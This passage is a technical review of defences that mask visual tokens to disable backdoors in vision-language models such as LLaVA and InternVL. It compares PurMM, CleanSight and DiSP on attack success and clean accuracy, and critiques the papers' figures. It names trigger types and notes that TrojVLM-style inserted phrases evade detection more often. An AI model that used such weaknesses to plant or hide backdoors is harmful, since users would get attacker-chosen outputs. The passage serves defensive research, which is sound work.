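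This average is biased towards tokens near the top of the picture, which come first in the sequence, because early positions have fewer tokens to attend to and give each a larger share. Suppose an input has 30 instruction tokens, 576 visual tokens and 24 question tokens, and every position divides its attention evenly among all the tokens it can attend to. The first visual token then has v = 0.0050 and the last has v = 0.0016, a threefold difference unrelated to the image. Real attention is uneven, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice. It could cause PurMM to hide some harmless tokens near the top, but it can't explain why PurMM found a trigger at the centre of the image.

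Next, PurMM uses K-means to group the visual tokens in each layer by their value of v. K-means divides numbers into K groups so that each number is close to the average of its group. PurMM treats the tokens in the group with the highest average as the suspect tokens for that layer.

If four trigger tokens have values near 0.02 and all others lie between 0.001 and 0.003, the highest group will probably contain only those four. But K-means also produces a highest group when there is no trigger. With two groups and values spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.003, that group would contain about half of the tokens. This step therefore doesn't ensure that a clean image loses fewer tokens than a triggered one. The size of the highest group depends heavily on K, which the paper's main text doesn't give.

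Jiang and colleagues tried two other clustering methods. DBSCAN, which groups nearby values without needing the number of groups in advance, had a recovery performance of 83.29% on ScienceQA, compared with 83.94% for K-means. A Gaussian mixture model, which fits several bell curves to the values, had 78.33%. The researchers describe the differences as insignificant, although the Gaussian mixture model's 5.6-point loss seems worth considering. On Flickr30k captions, all three methods scored within 1.3 points of one another.

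### Filtering suspects by position

PurMM combines the suspected tokens from every layer into one set. Jiang and colleagues found that this set contained too many harmless tokens, so they added a filter based on their observation that attention to a trigger is strongest in the deeper layers.

For a model with 32 layers, the filter uses the suspects from layers 17 to 32 as reference points. It arranges the visual tokens in their original grid and marks the 3 × 3 block around each reference token. From the full set of suspects, PurMM keeps only those inside these blocks as the final set.

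The filter never removes a suspect token that the deeper layers selected, because each one is a reference token at the centre of its own block. It removes suspects that only the first half of the model selected and that are more than one step from any reference token. If the deeper layers select just the four tokens under Jiang and colleagues' black square, the blocks cover a 4 × 4 area, and PurMM hides between four and 16 tokens, depending on how many of the surrounding tokens the shallow layers selected. If the deeper layers also select many harmless tokens, the filter keeps them all as suspects.

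Removing the filter lowered recovery performance from 83.94% to 75.81% on ScienceQA and from 65.37 to 47.53 on Flickr30k captions. Captions often need information from more of the picture than multiple-choice questions do, so the larger drop on Flickr30k is consistent with the unfiltered set containing too many tokens.

PurMM selects the tokens to hide using attention from layers up to the last one. By then, the trigger has already passed through the entire model, so PurMM has to zero the selected tokens and run the model a second time.

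The filter's formula also assumes a square grid whose side is the square root of the number of visual tokens. That works for LLaVA-1.5, which has a 24 × 24 grid. But in Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the number of visual tokens depends on the image's resolution (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Tokens Are Equal*). For such models, a defender would have to use the grid's actual height and width, which is a simple change.

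### Checking the input before masking it

CleanSight, Zhang and colleagues' method, first tests whether the input looks poisoned and intervenes only if it does. It calculates the ratio of visual to text attention, described earlier, for every head in layers 10, 11 and 12.

Zhang and colleagues chose those layers with a method from earlier research on how information moves through such models. The method blocks attention between image and text in one part of the model at a time and measures how much the answers worsen. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image begins to influence the text noticeably around layer 10 and does so most strongly between layers 12 and 14. Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to repeat this test on any other architecture.

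LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each layer, so each input gives a list s of 96 ratios. CleanSight calculates the same list for about 200 clean examples and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each entry. It then scores a new input by its distance from the clean average:

d = √( Σ ((s_k − μ_k) / σ_k)² )

Zhang and colleagues call this a whitened distance. Dividing by σ stops heads with naturally variable ratios from dominating the result. Full whitening would also remove correlations between heads, which this formula ignores.

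On a typical clean input, each of the 96 terms is about 1, so d is about √96 = 9.8. If a trigger raised the ratio in ten heads by ten standard deviations each, those heads would add about 1,000 under the square root, and d would be about 33. Because the differences are squared, an unusually low ratio also raises d. This is useful because *TCAP* found that some heads shift attention away from the image when a trigger is present.

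CleanSight treats an input as poisoned if its distance is above the 99th percentile of the clean examples' distances. With 200 examples, only two are above that threshold, so about 1% of ordinary inputs should be too, if they resemble the examples. The estimate is less reliable with fewer examples, but with about ten, Zhang and colleagues could still keep false alarms below roughly 20%.

Once CleanSight flags an input, it reads the attention weights from the latest position in layer 12. It selects every visual token whose weight from any head exceeds a threshold τ, then blocks attention to those tokens in all heads from layer 13 onwards for the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues prefer checking each head separately to averaging across heads, which could dilute a strong signal in one head.

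Unlike PurMM, CleanSight makes its decision partway through the model, so it can apply the block during the same run.

### How much of the image does CleanSight hide?

Which tokens a defender hides depends mainly on the threshold τ, which is 0.0001 in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested other thresholds separately, assuming a perfect detector. Based on that test, they recommend τ = 0.001 because it also kept answers to triggered images about as good as answers to clean images.

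If a head gave all of its attention to the image and divided it evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, each would get 1/576 = 0.0017, which is above both thresholds. With the same even split, a head exceeds τ = 0.0001 on every visual token once it gives the image 5.8% of its attention, and exceeds τ = 0.001 once it gives the image more than 57.6%.

The head in the earlier example gives 0.40 of its attention to four trigger tokens and 0.10 to the other 572 image tokens. If those 572 tokens share the 0.10 evenly, each gets 0.00017. CleanSight then hides only the four trigger tokens at τ = 0.001, but the entire image at τ = 0.0001.

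Attention to the rest of an image is rarely even, so some tokens would normally fall below the lower threshold in any one head. But a token stays visible only if all 32 heads give it no more than τ. Under the main setting, the visible tokens can together hold at most 5.8% of any head's attention. CleanSight may therefore well hide most of the image when it flags an input, although the paper describes the hidden tokens as suspicious ones with abnormally high attention. This conclusion is inferred from the threshold rather than from a count of hidden tokens.

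Several of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this inference. When they switched off the detector and applied the masking step to every input, scores on clean VQAv2 images fell by about 9 to 14 points, depending on the backdoor. The selected tokens therefore matter to the answer, at least on clean images. CleanSight also stops triggers that cover the whole image. If every visual token carries part of such a trigger, hiding only a few would probably not be enough.

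Another test used a patch backdoor trained to spread the model's attention evenly over the visual tokens. This should make it harder for CleanSight to single out the trigger, but ASR still fell from 89.4% to zero. Zhang and colleagues think that small peaks in attention remained and revealed the trigger. A simpler explanation is a low threshold. If attention were perfectly even, any head that gives the image more than 5.8% of its attention would cause CleanSight to hide every visual token, including the trigger.

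The failure of random 90% masking doesn't show whether CleanSight hides a few well-chosen tokens or more than 90% of them.

The model can still have visual information when the whole image is hidden, because the question's tokens can draw on the image up to layer 12. If the defence usually works this way, its success depends more on when it cuts off the image than on which tokens it selects. A simple control would block every visual token after layer 12 and compare the results with CleanSight's, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

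The effect of a fixed τ also depends on how many visual tokens the model uses. LLaVA-NeXT can use 2,880, in which case an even share of purely visual attention is 0.00035. The recommended threshold of 0.001 is almost three times that share, but only about 58% of an even share in LLaVA-1.5. Expressing the threshold as a multiple of the even share would make it easier to transfer between models.

### Choosing the settings without knowing the trigger

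Each method has a setting that largely determines how much of the image the model loses: the masked share in DiSP, the number of groups in PurMM, and τ in CleanSight. Defenders cannot directly find the best value because they have no triggered images to test it on.

Wan and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so they could measure how ASR fell as they masked a larger share. Zhang and colleagues could likewise measure how ASR changed with τ. A defender with only clean images can measure only how masking affects normal answers, and choosing on that basis alone will usually mean hiding as little as possible. CleanSight's detection threshold doesn't have this problem because it depends only on clean examples.

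Defenders could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and choose the settings that stop it, but those settings might not stop other triggers. Zhang and colleagues found that a blended image required a somewhat lower τ than the other triggers because attention to it was spread over more tokens. A τ just low enough to stop a patch could therefore be too high to stop a blended image.

Besides saliency and attention, a defender could use a token's distance from the language model's feature space. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove visual tokens that lie far from this space, on the theory that such tokens are unfamiliar inputs and can cause unpredictable output. They do this to defend against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and to reduce hallucinations. A trigger's tokens might also lie far from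 that space, since the projector learned to give them an unusual effect, but this is a guess.

Wei and colleagues measured how sharply each token's vector changes direction from one layer to the next. For an image trigger in LLaVA, the abnormal changes were mostly in the visual tokens of the deeper layers. They reported averages over all visual tokens and used the signal to repair the model. The signal may or may not be precise enough to locate a trigger within an image.

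The table compares the masking steps of the methods. The entry for DiSP leaves out its later fine-tuning.

| Method | Signal | Access to the model | Clean data | Share hidden | Does it mask every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | Differences from a restored image, and changes in the label | Labels only, plus a separate masked autoencoder | None | At most 25% of image patches | It processes every image, but the number of patches varies |
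| DiSP | Estimated effect of each token on the answer | Gradients and visual tokens | None | 30% for LLaDA-V, 50% for LaViDa | Yes |
| PurMM | Attention to each token, averaged over heads, in all layers | Attention weights and visual tokens | None | Varies; the main text gives no figure | Yes |
| CleanSight | Ratio of visual to text attention for detection, then attention to each token | Attention weights, and the ability to change them during a run | About 200 examples | Not reported; possibly most of the image at τ = 0.0001 | No, only inputs it flags |

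## How far does masking reduce attack success?

In published tests on LLaVA, masking reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of patch backdoors from 83–100% to at most 5.4%, with no change to the weights. It was less effective on InternVL, another open model, and, in later tests, against TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise sensible answer. Most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced PurMM and CleanSight. DiSP's headline figures are for models that Wan and colleagues fine-tuned after masking, so they can't be compared with the results above.

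### PurMM against a black square

Jiang and colleagues planted their backdoor, in which a black square triggers a fixed refusal, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B at a 10% poisoning rate. They tested the models on ScienceQA, IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams) and Flickr30k captions.

They also ran three defences that clean the image before the model receives it. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with a pretrained diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. ZIP degrades the image and regenerates it. SampDetox adds light noise everywhere, then heavy noise where a trigger seems to be, and removes both. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

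| Model and dataset | No defence | DiffPure | ZIP | SampDetox | PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55 | 80.81 | 74.91 | 92.17 | 0.84 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40 | 80.41 | 67.57 | 85.85 | 4.04 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.00 | 36.80 | 20.30 | 62.10 | 5.40 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47 | 79.87 | 72.43 | 89.24 | 8.53 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07 | 86.86 | 76.61 | 88.71 | 31.52 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.50 | 22.40 | 33.70 | 47.80 | 27.30 |

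Jiang and colleagues write that PurMM has the lowest attack success rate in every setting, but DiffPure's was lower on InternVL's captions, at 22.40% against PurMM's 27.30%. However, DiffPure lowered the caption score on clean images from 47.84 to 35.10, while PurMM lowered it only to 46.19.

### The gap between LLaVA and InternVL

On IconQA and Flickr30k, PurMM reduced InternVL's attack success rate to about a third of its original value. LLaVA's rate fell to 5% and 7% of its original value, respectively. Jiang and colleagues describe PurMM's performance on InternVL as excellent, and they don't explain in the main text why the results for the two models differ.

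One possible cause is token size. If InternVL2.5 uses the same grid as InternVL3.5, each visual token represents 28 × 28 pixels of a 448-pixel image. The black square is also 28 pixels wide, but it sits where four tokens meet, so it covers only a quarter of each. In LLaVA, the square covers 56% of each of its four tokens. A trigger token that is mostly ordinary picture may attract less attention, and PurMM's clustering could then miss it. Still, without a defense, the trigger activated the backdoor on 97% of ScienceQA inputs.

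InternVL models can also adapt to an image's resolution. If the software split a large image into several views, the trigger square could appear in more than one, and PurMM would have to find every copy. The tokens would also no longer form the single square grid that PurMM's filter assumes, but that alone wouldn't let the trigger through, because the filter always keeps the tokens that the deeper layers selected.

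These are guesses, and neither easily explains why InternVL's ASR was almost four times as high on IconQA as on ScienceQA. Counting the trigger tokens PurMM selected in each model would show whether the selection failed or the trigger's signal remained in other tokens.

### Does the right answer come back?

Jiang and colleagues also measured recovery performance for LLaVA. The figures are percentage accuracy for the two question sets and CIDEr for Flickr30k.

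| Dataset | Clean images, no defence | Triggered images, no defence | Triggered images, ZIP | Triggered images, PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 87.26 | 0.35 | 23.15 | 83.94 |
| IconQA | 82.30 | 11.11 | 25.84 | 72.56 |
| Flickr30k | 71.23 | 11.23 | 42.97 | 65.37 |

PurMM restored most of the lost performance on all three datasets. On ScienceQA, it seems to have restored all the accuracy it could with masking. If every remaining refusal counts as a wrong answer, accuracy on the triggered questions where the attack failed was 83.94 / 0.9916 = 84.7%, close to the 84.6% accuracy on clean images with PurMM running.

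The same calculation for IconQA gives an accuracy of 75.6% on triggered questions where the attack failed, against 80.1% on clean images. On some of these questions, therefore, the model no longer refused but still answered incorrectly, which ASR doesn't measure.

### CleanSight against six attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested more kinds of trigger on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with half of the 3,000 training examples poisoned. They used two question sets, VQAv2 and OKVQA, and two caption sets, COCO and Flickr8k. OKVQA's questions require knowledge from outside the picture.

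Four of the attacks replaced the whole answer with the attacker's fixed phrase. Their triggers were a patch, a blended image, an invisible pattern (ISSBA) and warping (WaNet). The other two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, inserted the phrase into an otherwise normal answer. Both used a patch trigger, and VLOOD took its poisoned examples from outside the original training set.

Without a defence, all six attacks succeeded on at least 92% of triggered images. The next table gives the lowest and highest ASR (%) across the four datasets for CleanSight and three of the pixel-level defences.

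| Attack | CleanSight | ZIP | BDMAE | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0–1.56 | 34.25–85.16 | 26.95–88.28 | 40.62–94.53 |
| Blended image | 0–2.73 | 65.23–99.22 | 96.09–100 | 90.23–100 |
| ISSBA | 0 | 52.34–74.22 | 87.50–100 | 82.42–98.05 |
| WaNet | 0–0.39 | 1.95–7.03 | 98.83–99.61 | 78.52–95.70 |
| TrojVLM | 0–4.74 | 68.36–89.84 | 44.53–80.86 | 77.73–98.44 |
| VLOOD | 0–2.18 | 76.17–95.31 | 51.95–86.33 | 82.81–99.61 |

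With CleanSight, the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 4.74%, for TrojVLM on OKVQA. TrojVLM was also the hardest attack to suppress on VQAv2 and Flickr8k, although its ASR on COCO was zero.

The reported ASRs of 0 are approximate. Most of the rates in these tables are multiples of 1/256, so the test sets probably had 256 images. An attack that fails on all 256 could have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The results for ISSBA on VQAv2 are also slightly inconsistent, as the main results give an ASR of 0 and a later table gives 3.14% for the same full method. Neither point changes the comparison with the other defences.

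These attacks are easy to score because the evaluator only has to look for a fixed phrase in the output. The backdoors in *BadToken*, which change one word of a correct description, would be harder to score and may also affect attention differently. The PurMM and CleanSight results don't cover this kind of attack.

Zhang and colleagues don't report recovery performance in their main tables, but they measured it on VQAv2 in a separate test of the masking threshold τ. As they lowered τ, the score on triggered images first rose because the method masked more trigger tokens, then fell slightly as it began to mask useful ones. At the recommended τ of about 0.001, ASR was almost zero even for the blended image, which needed a slightly lower threshold than the other triggers. The main experiments used a τ of 0.0001, so the ASR in the main tables and the best recovery result come from different settings.

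### Why the pixel-level defences did worse

BDMAE failed almost completely against blended images, ISSBA and WaNet, as expected of a method for local triggers. It also did poorly against patches, but Zhang and colleagues ran it without its label score and with the settings from its tests on image classifiers. A version built for models that generate text might do better.

ZIP was much more successful against warping, with an ASR of 7.03% or less on every dataset. The simple blur that Zhang and colleagues tried left the same attack at 98.8% or more. ZIP also converts the picture to greyscale and then regenerates it, which probably removes the slight bending that WaNet relies on. This result contradicts the idea that changing the pixels can't undo a backdoor in these models. CleanSight's ASR on warping was only a few percentage points lower than ZIP's.

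The two papers report similar results for pixel-level defences against patches. In both, ZIP and SampDetox failed to stop most attacks on LLaVA's question answering but did better on captions. The papers share no authors and used different training methods and target phrases, so one group's careless set-up is unlikely to explain the weak baselines. The defences' effectiveness also depends on the model. On InstructBLIP, another open model, ZIP reduced the patch's ASR on VQAv2 to 28.26%, compared with 98.05% on Qwen2-VL-7B.

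### Other models and weaker poisoning

Zhang and colleagues repeated their VQAv2 tests on other models, using the patch, blended-image and ISSBA triggers. CleanSight reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three triggers on LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

CleanSight's success on InstructBLIP probably doesn't depend on finding the trigger's location. A module called the Q-Former extracts InstructBLIP's visual tokens from the encoded image as a whole, rather than producing one for each patch, so a token need not correspond to any particular place in the image.

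The exceptions were on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the attacker used LoRA, where the patch still worked on 5.08% of triggered inputs and ISSBA on 3.02%. Unlike projector tuning, LoRA can change how the language model itself distributes attention, but the small increase in attack success rate suggests that this didn't remove the signal CleanSight uses.

All of these models have open weights, and the backdoors were in the projector or in LoRA weights. The malicious developer that Yuan and colleagues describe trains every parameter, including the vision encoder, and so has more ways to plant a backdoor than these experiments cover.

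Masking also worked when the attacker poisoned less of the training data. Jiang and colleagues report that with PurMM on ScienceQA, ASR was 1.14% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 0.84% at 10% and 2.88% at 15%, and recovery performance stayed above 82%. Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoning rates on VQAv2. Each entry gives the ASR in per cent without and with CleanSight.

| Poisoning rate | Patch | Blended image | ISSBA |
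|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 |
| 10% | 98.8 → 0 | 92.6 → 0 | 37.1 → 0.03 |
| 1% | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 2.7 | 57.0 → 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

At a rate of 0.1%, only three of the 3,000 examples carried the trigger and no backdoor formed, so the last row provides no evidence about the defence. At 1%, 30 examples were enough for the patch to work every time. At about the same rate in *BackdoorVLM*, a small patch never worked, so the minimum needed depends on the set-up. ISSBA worked less often at 10% than at 1%, which suggests results vary between training runs at these lower rates.

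The attacks that still succeeded at 1% were mostly ones that CleanSight failed to detect. Its detector missed about 3% of the images with the blended trigger. With an undefended ASR of 87.5%, those images alone would produce an ASR of about 2.6%, close to the 2.7% that remained. In this test, masking nearly always stopped the attack when CleanSight applied it.

### Re-tests on standard attacks

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared PurMM and CleanSight directly. Both reduced the ASR of a patch backdoor to 0%, which agrees with the original papers. Against TrojVLM, however, the ASR was still 50.0% with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight.

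This test is independent of PurMM but not of CleanSight, since three of its six authors also wrote the CleanSight paper. The paper reporting the test also promotes a competing defence that repairs the model's weights. But those three authors had little reason to make their earlier method look worse than it is, so the 11.7% deserves some trust.

In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well CleanSight's detector separates triggered from clean COCO images. Six of the paper's nine authors also worked on CleanSight. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The detector scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the patch, blended image, ISSBA and WaNet, but only 0.85 on TrojVLM and 0.89 on VLOOD.

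AUROC limits how many triggered images a detector can catch. Suppose it flags a share F of clean images and a share T of triggered ones. AUROC is the area under the curve of T against F, and that curve never falls, so

T ≤ AUROC / (1 − F)

With an AUROC of 0.85, CleanSight misses at least 14% of TrojVLM's triggered images if it flags 1% of clean images, and at least 10.5% if it flags 5%. The missed images go through unmasked. Without a defence, TrojVLM worked on 99.74% of triggered COCO images in this study, so nearly all the missed images should produce the attacker's phrase.

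These estimates are close to the 11.7% that Yang and colleagues found and well above the 0% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TrojVLM on COCO. The later figures are more believable for this attack because two different measurements support them. Different training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their data, and their tests with less poison didn't include TrojVLM.

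TrojVLM may be harder for CleanSight to detect because of where the attacker's phrase appears. Yang and colleagues point out that TrojVLM inserts the phrase at a random position in the caption, which makes a subtler anomaly. CleanSight measures attention from the latest position in the text. When an attack replaces the answer with the attacker's phrase, the first word is already part of that phrase, but TrojVLM's captions may begin normally. If CleanSight decides at the first word, attention may still look normal there. Checking again at later words would test this explanation.

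The trigger's shape probably doesn't explain PurMM's failures on TrojVLM. TrojVLM used a patch in the original CleanSight experiments, and if Yang and colleagues did the same, PurMM failed on half of the images with a trigger it otherwise handles well. In tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, TCAP, which also uses attention to find poisoned inputs, had an AUROC of 1.00 for the ordinary patch attack but 0.69 for TrojVLM. This fits the earlier conjecture that TrojVLM shifts attention only mildly.

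Wei and colleagues ran a broader evaluation covering 36 combinations of model, attack and target, but they compared only methods that change the weights, so their results provide no further check on masking.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested seven methods that discard visual tokens to make a model faster. Each kept only 64 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, yet the patch backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered images from COCO and VQAv2. FastV and SparseVLM, which select tokens by attention inside the language model, left the ASR of all six standard attacks above 98%. DivPrune, which keeps tokens that differ from one another, sometimes did much better. It reduced TrojVLM's ASR to 39.45% on COCO and ISSBA's to 14.71% on VQAv2, but TrojVLM still succeeded on 91.93% of VQAv2 inputs. Discarding most visual tokens to save computing power is therefore not a reliable defense against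 backdoors.

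## What does masking cost on ordinary inputs?

Masking visual tokens to disable a trigger can also make a model worse at ordinary questions. Wan and colleagues measured this loss on three backdoored versions of LLaDA-V. When the trigger was present, one model refused to answer, one put a fixed string before its answer, and one called a dog a boat. The researchers masked a growing share of the visual tokens, recorded the attack success rate (ASR) on the poisoned training data, and tested clean performance on MMMU.

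Masking sharply reduced the attack success rate for all three models, while their MMMU scores fell much more slowly. With 45% of the visual tokens masked, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their unmasked score. Backdoored LLaDA-V models score between 47% and 50% on MMMU, so the loss was roughly five percentage points.

Five points may be a larger loss than it seems, because most MMMU questions are multiple-choice. If guessing scored 25%, a model that fell from 48% to 43% would lose more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. But DiSP masks only 30% of the tokens in LLaDA-V, so the loss there should be smaller. It masks 50% in LaViDa, which this test didn't include.

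Masking generally lowered ASR, but the refusal model's ASR rose slightly at around 75% masking, probably because the metric also counts refusals caused by missing visual information. Wan and colleagues report no such rise for the other two models. This fits their explanation, since missing information should not make a model output a fixed string or call a dog a boat. If they are right, masking clean images at the same rate should also produce more refusals, and users would miss answers that the model could have given from the full image.

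### Masking every input

PurMM also masks every input. Jiang and colleagues measured clean performance under PurMM, random zeroing of 20% of the visual tokens, and SparseVLM, which discards tokens to save computation. The figures are percentage accuracy for the two question sets and CIDEr for Flickr30k.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Random 20% | SparseVLM | PurMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 87.26 | 84.37 | 86.76 | 84.63 |
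| LLaVA, IconQA | 82.30 | 81.92 | 81.25 | 80.07 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.23 | 68.77 | 67.91 | 66.22 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.92 | 95.22 | 97.42 | 90.33 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 97.21 | 93.27 | 96.69 | 93.94 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 47.84 | 47.05 | 47.50 | 46.19 |

Masking lowered LLaVA's question-answering scores by 2 to 3 points, but it more than quadrupled InternVL's error rate on ScienceQA, from 2.1% to 9.7%. Jiang and colleagues call the decrease in performance slight, which is fair for LLaVA's result but not for InternVL's.

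Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss on clean images to the removal of tokens in the trigger region, but clean images have no trigger region. A more likely cause is that PurMM's clustering selects some tokens even when there is no trigger. In four of the six rows, the loss was larger than from zeroing a random fifth of the tokens. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many tokens PurMM hides on clean images. If it hides fewer than a fifth, the tokens it hides must matter more than average.

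The loss may also depend on the backdoor. With PurMM, LLaVA scored 79.51% on clean ScienceQA images when the planted trigger was what the paper calls "pixel" and 78.08% when it was a logo, compared with 84.63% for the black square. The main text doesn't give these models' scores without PurMM, so some of the difference may come from the fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues also use a single score, the average of clean performance and 100 minus ASR, which gives ordinary and triggered inputs equal weight. A deployed model will probably receive far more ordinary images than triggered ones, although one successful attack could do more harm than many wrong answers. A deployer should therefore look at the two numbers separately.

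### Masking only suspicious inputs

CleanSight checks each input and masks only those it flags. To measure the check's effect, Zhang and colleagues switched it off and masked every input. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on clean VQAv2 questions.

| Planted trigger | No defence | CleanSight | CleanSight without its detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 62.89 | 62.63 | 52.47 |
| Blended image | 67.06 | 68.36 | 53.91 |
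| ISSBA | 65.49 | 63.02 | 54.30 |

CleanSight's masking step is therefore quite harmful to ordinary answers, and the method depends on using it rarely. Its average cost is

expected loss = false-alarm rate × loss on a flagged input

For the patch backdoor, CleanSight wrongly flagged 4% of clean inputs. Masking every input lowered the score by about 10 points, so masking only the flagged inputs should lower it by about 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points, assuming that masking affects them as much as the average input.

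Masking reduces accuracy only on the inputs that are flagged. Out of 1,000 ordinary questions, CleanSight would leave 960 untouched and mask 40, and the model would get about four more of those 40 wrong. Asking again wouldn't help, because the same image and question would normally raise the same false alarm. An organisation might also see many more false alarms if its images differ from the 200 clean examples, as they would if a hospital used everyday photographs as its examples. Zhang and colleagues don't test such a mismatch.

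Zhang and colleagues report false-alarm rates for 18 settings. The rates ranged from 0% to 8% and averaged about 3%, compared with the 1% expected from the detection threshold. With only 200 clean examples, the estimate of what counts as normal may be too narrow.

In some tests, masking lowered scores on clean questions by well over 0.4 points. The drop was 2.0 to 6.0 points on Qwen2-VL-7B, up to 4.5 points on LLaVA tuned with LoRA, and 6.1 points on OKVQA for the model with the warping backdoor. On the newer Qwen3-VL models, it was usually about a point or less, and at most 2.6.

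False alarms alone can explain the larger losses only if they were common. A question's score can fall by at most 100 points, so if the model answers unflagged questions as before, flagging 1% of clean inputs can lower the average by at most one point. A six-point loss on Qwen2-VL therefore means CleanSight flagged at least 6% of the clean inputs. If flagged inputs lost 10 points on average, as on LLaVA, it flagged about 60%. Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for Qwen2-VL, so it is unclear whether the detector flagged too many clean inputs or masking did more damage to the ones it flagged.

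The largest apparent change is probably an error in the table. For the VLOOD backdoor, CleanSight seems to raise the clean VQAv2 score from 53.65 to 64.97 and lower the OKVQA score from 66.54 to 53.26. The two undefended scores look swapped. Swapping them back would give losses of 1.6 points on VQAv2 and 0.4 on OKVQA, in line with most of the other results.

### Why a model can lose so many tokens

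Many visual tokens are redundant. Neighbouring patches of a lawn contain nearly the same information, and a question about a dog doesn't need most of them. Because of this redundancy, visual-token pruning can remove many tokens to make models faster. *When Text Matters* (Kang, Park et al., 2026) compared several pruning methods on recent models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SparseVLM removed 70% of the visual tokens without changing the score on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, and lowered the MMMU score by 0.34 points.

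The cost also depends on the layer at which masking starts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early layers have already extracted much of the image's information before the tokens are hidden, and their test without the detector gives this some support. CleanSight may have hidden most of the image after layer 12 in that test, yet the model kept 79% to 86% of its score on clean questions. Some VQAv2 questions are easy to guess without the image, though. Hiding the same tokens from the first layer onwards would show how much the early layers contribute.

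Pruning results tend to understate how much these defences harm performance on ordinary inputs, because efficiency methods try to keep the tokens that matter to the answer. FastV, for instance, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, whereas PurMM and CleanSight hide those tokens, and DiSP hides the most influential ones.

Kang and colleagues tested whether attention identifies the parts of an image that a question depends on. They divided each image into eight regions, masked one region at a time in every layer, and calculated

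h = L(region masked) − L(nothing masked)

Here L is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, so a large h means that the model needed the region. They then ranked the regions by h and by attention from the text. The two rankings agreed only weakly in the early layers but much better in the middle ones. As a control, they used attention from a different question about the same image. In the middle layers, this predicted the important regions less well, so attention there reflects the question and not just the most striking part of the image.

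Their own pruning method uses this result. It keeps the tokens that receive the most attention at the middle layer. After removing 80% of the visual tokens, it retained about 93% of the original performance, averaged over three models and eight benchmarks. Choosing the tokens a quarter of the way through the model retained only about 85% with the same amount of computation.

PurMM and CleanSight also rely on attention from the middle or later layers. On a triggered image, the tokens that get the most attention in those layers belong largely to the trigger, so hiding them loses little useful information. On a clean image, many of them probably belong to whatever the question is about, so hiding them can do much more harm. This difference is a good argument for a detector, and it may also be why PurMM lowered clean performance more than SparseVLM in every row of the earlier table, although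 the two methods may not remove the same number of tokens.

### Text, charts and other small details

How much performance drops also depends heavily on the task. The next table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B performed in Kang and colleagues' tests when FastV removed visual tokens. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, ChartQA about charts, and InfoVQA about infographics.

| Share removed | MMMU | NoCaps | TextVQA | ChartQA | InfoVQA |
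|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.67 | 63.54 | 82.95 | 83.48 | 81.19 |
| 70% | 49.44 | 63.11 | 74.54 | 43.60 | 42.53 |
| 80% | 47.11 | 61.51 | 67.10 | 29.12 | 33.96 |
| 90% | 45.89 | 55.95 | 49.64 | 19.40 | 27.99 |

The model kept 89% of its MMMU score but only 23% of its ChartQA score when 90% of its visual tokens were removed. Wan and colleagues' LLaDA-V models also kept about 89% to 91% of their MMMU score at 45% masking. These results show that a good MMMU score is a poor guide to performance on tasks that depend on small details. They don't show that DiSP's masks would ruin chart reading, because the models and selection methods differ.

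Removing a smaller share of tokens can also make models worse at reading text in images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of the visual tokens, the same share that DiSP masks in LLaDA-V. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about a quarter of its score on both TextVQA, where it fell from 0.485 to 0.359, and DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, where it fell from 0.216 to 0.162. Qwen3-VL-8B lost a smaller share of its score, falling from 0.828 to 0.795 on TextVQA and from 0.940 to 0.846 on DocVQA.

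These selectors were meant to favour tokens relevant to the question, but random selection did better in all four cases, so much of the loss may come from poor selection rather than the number of tokens removed. DiSP could do better or worse, though its preference for influential tokens is some reason to expect worse.

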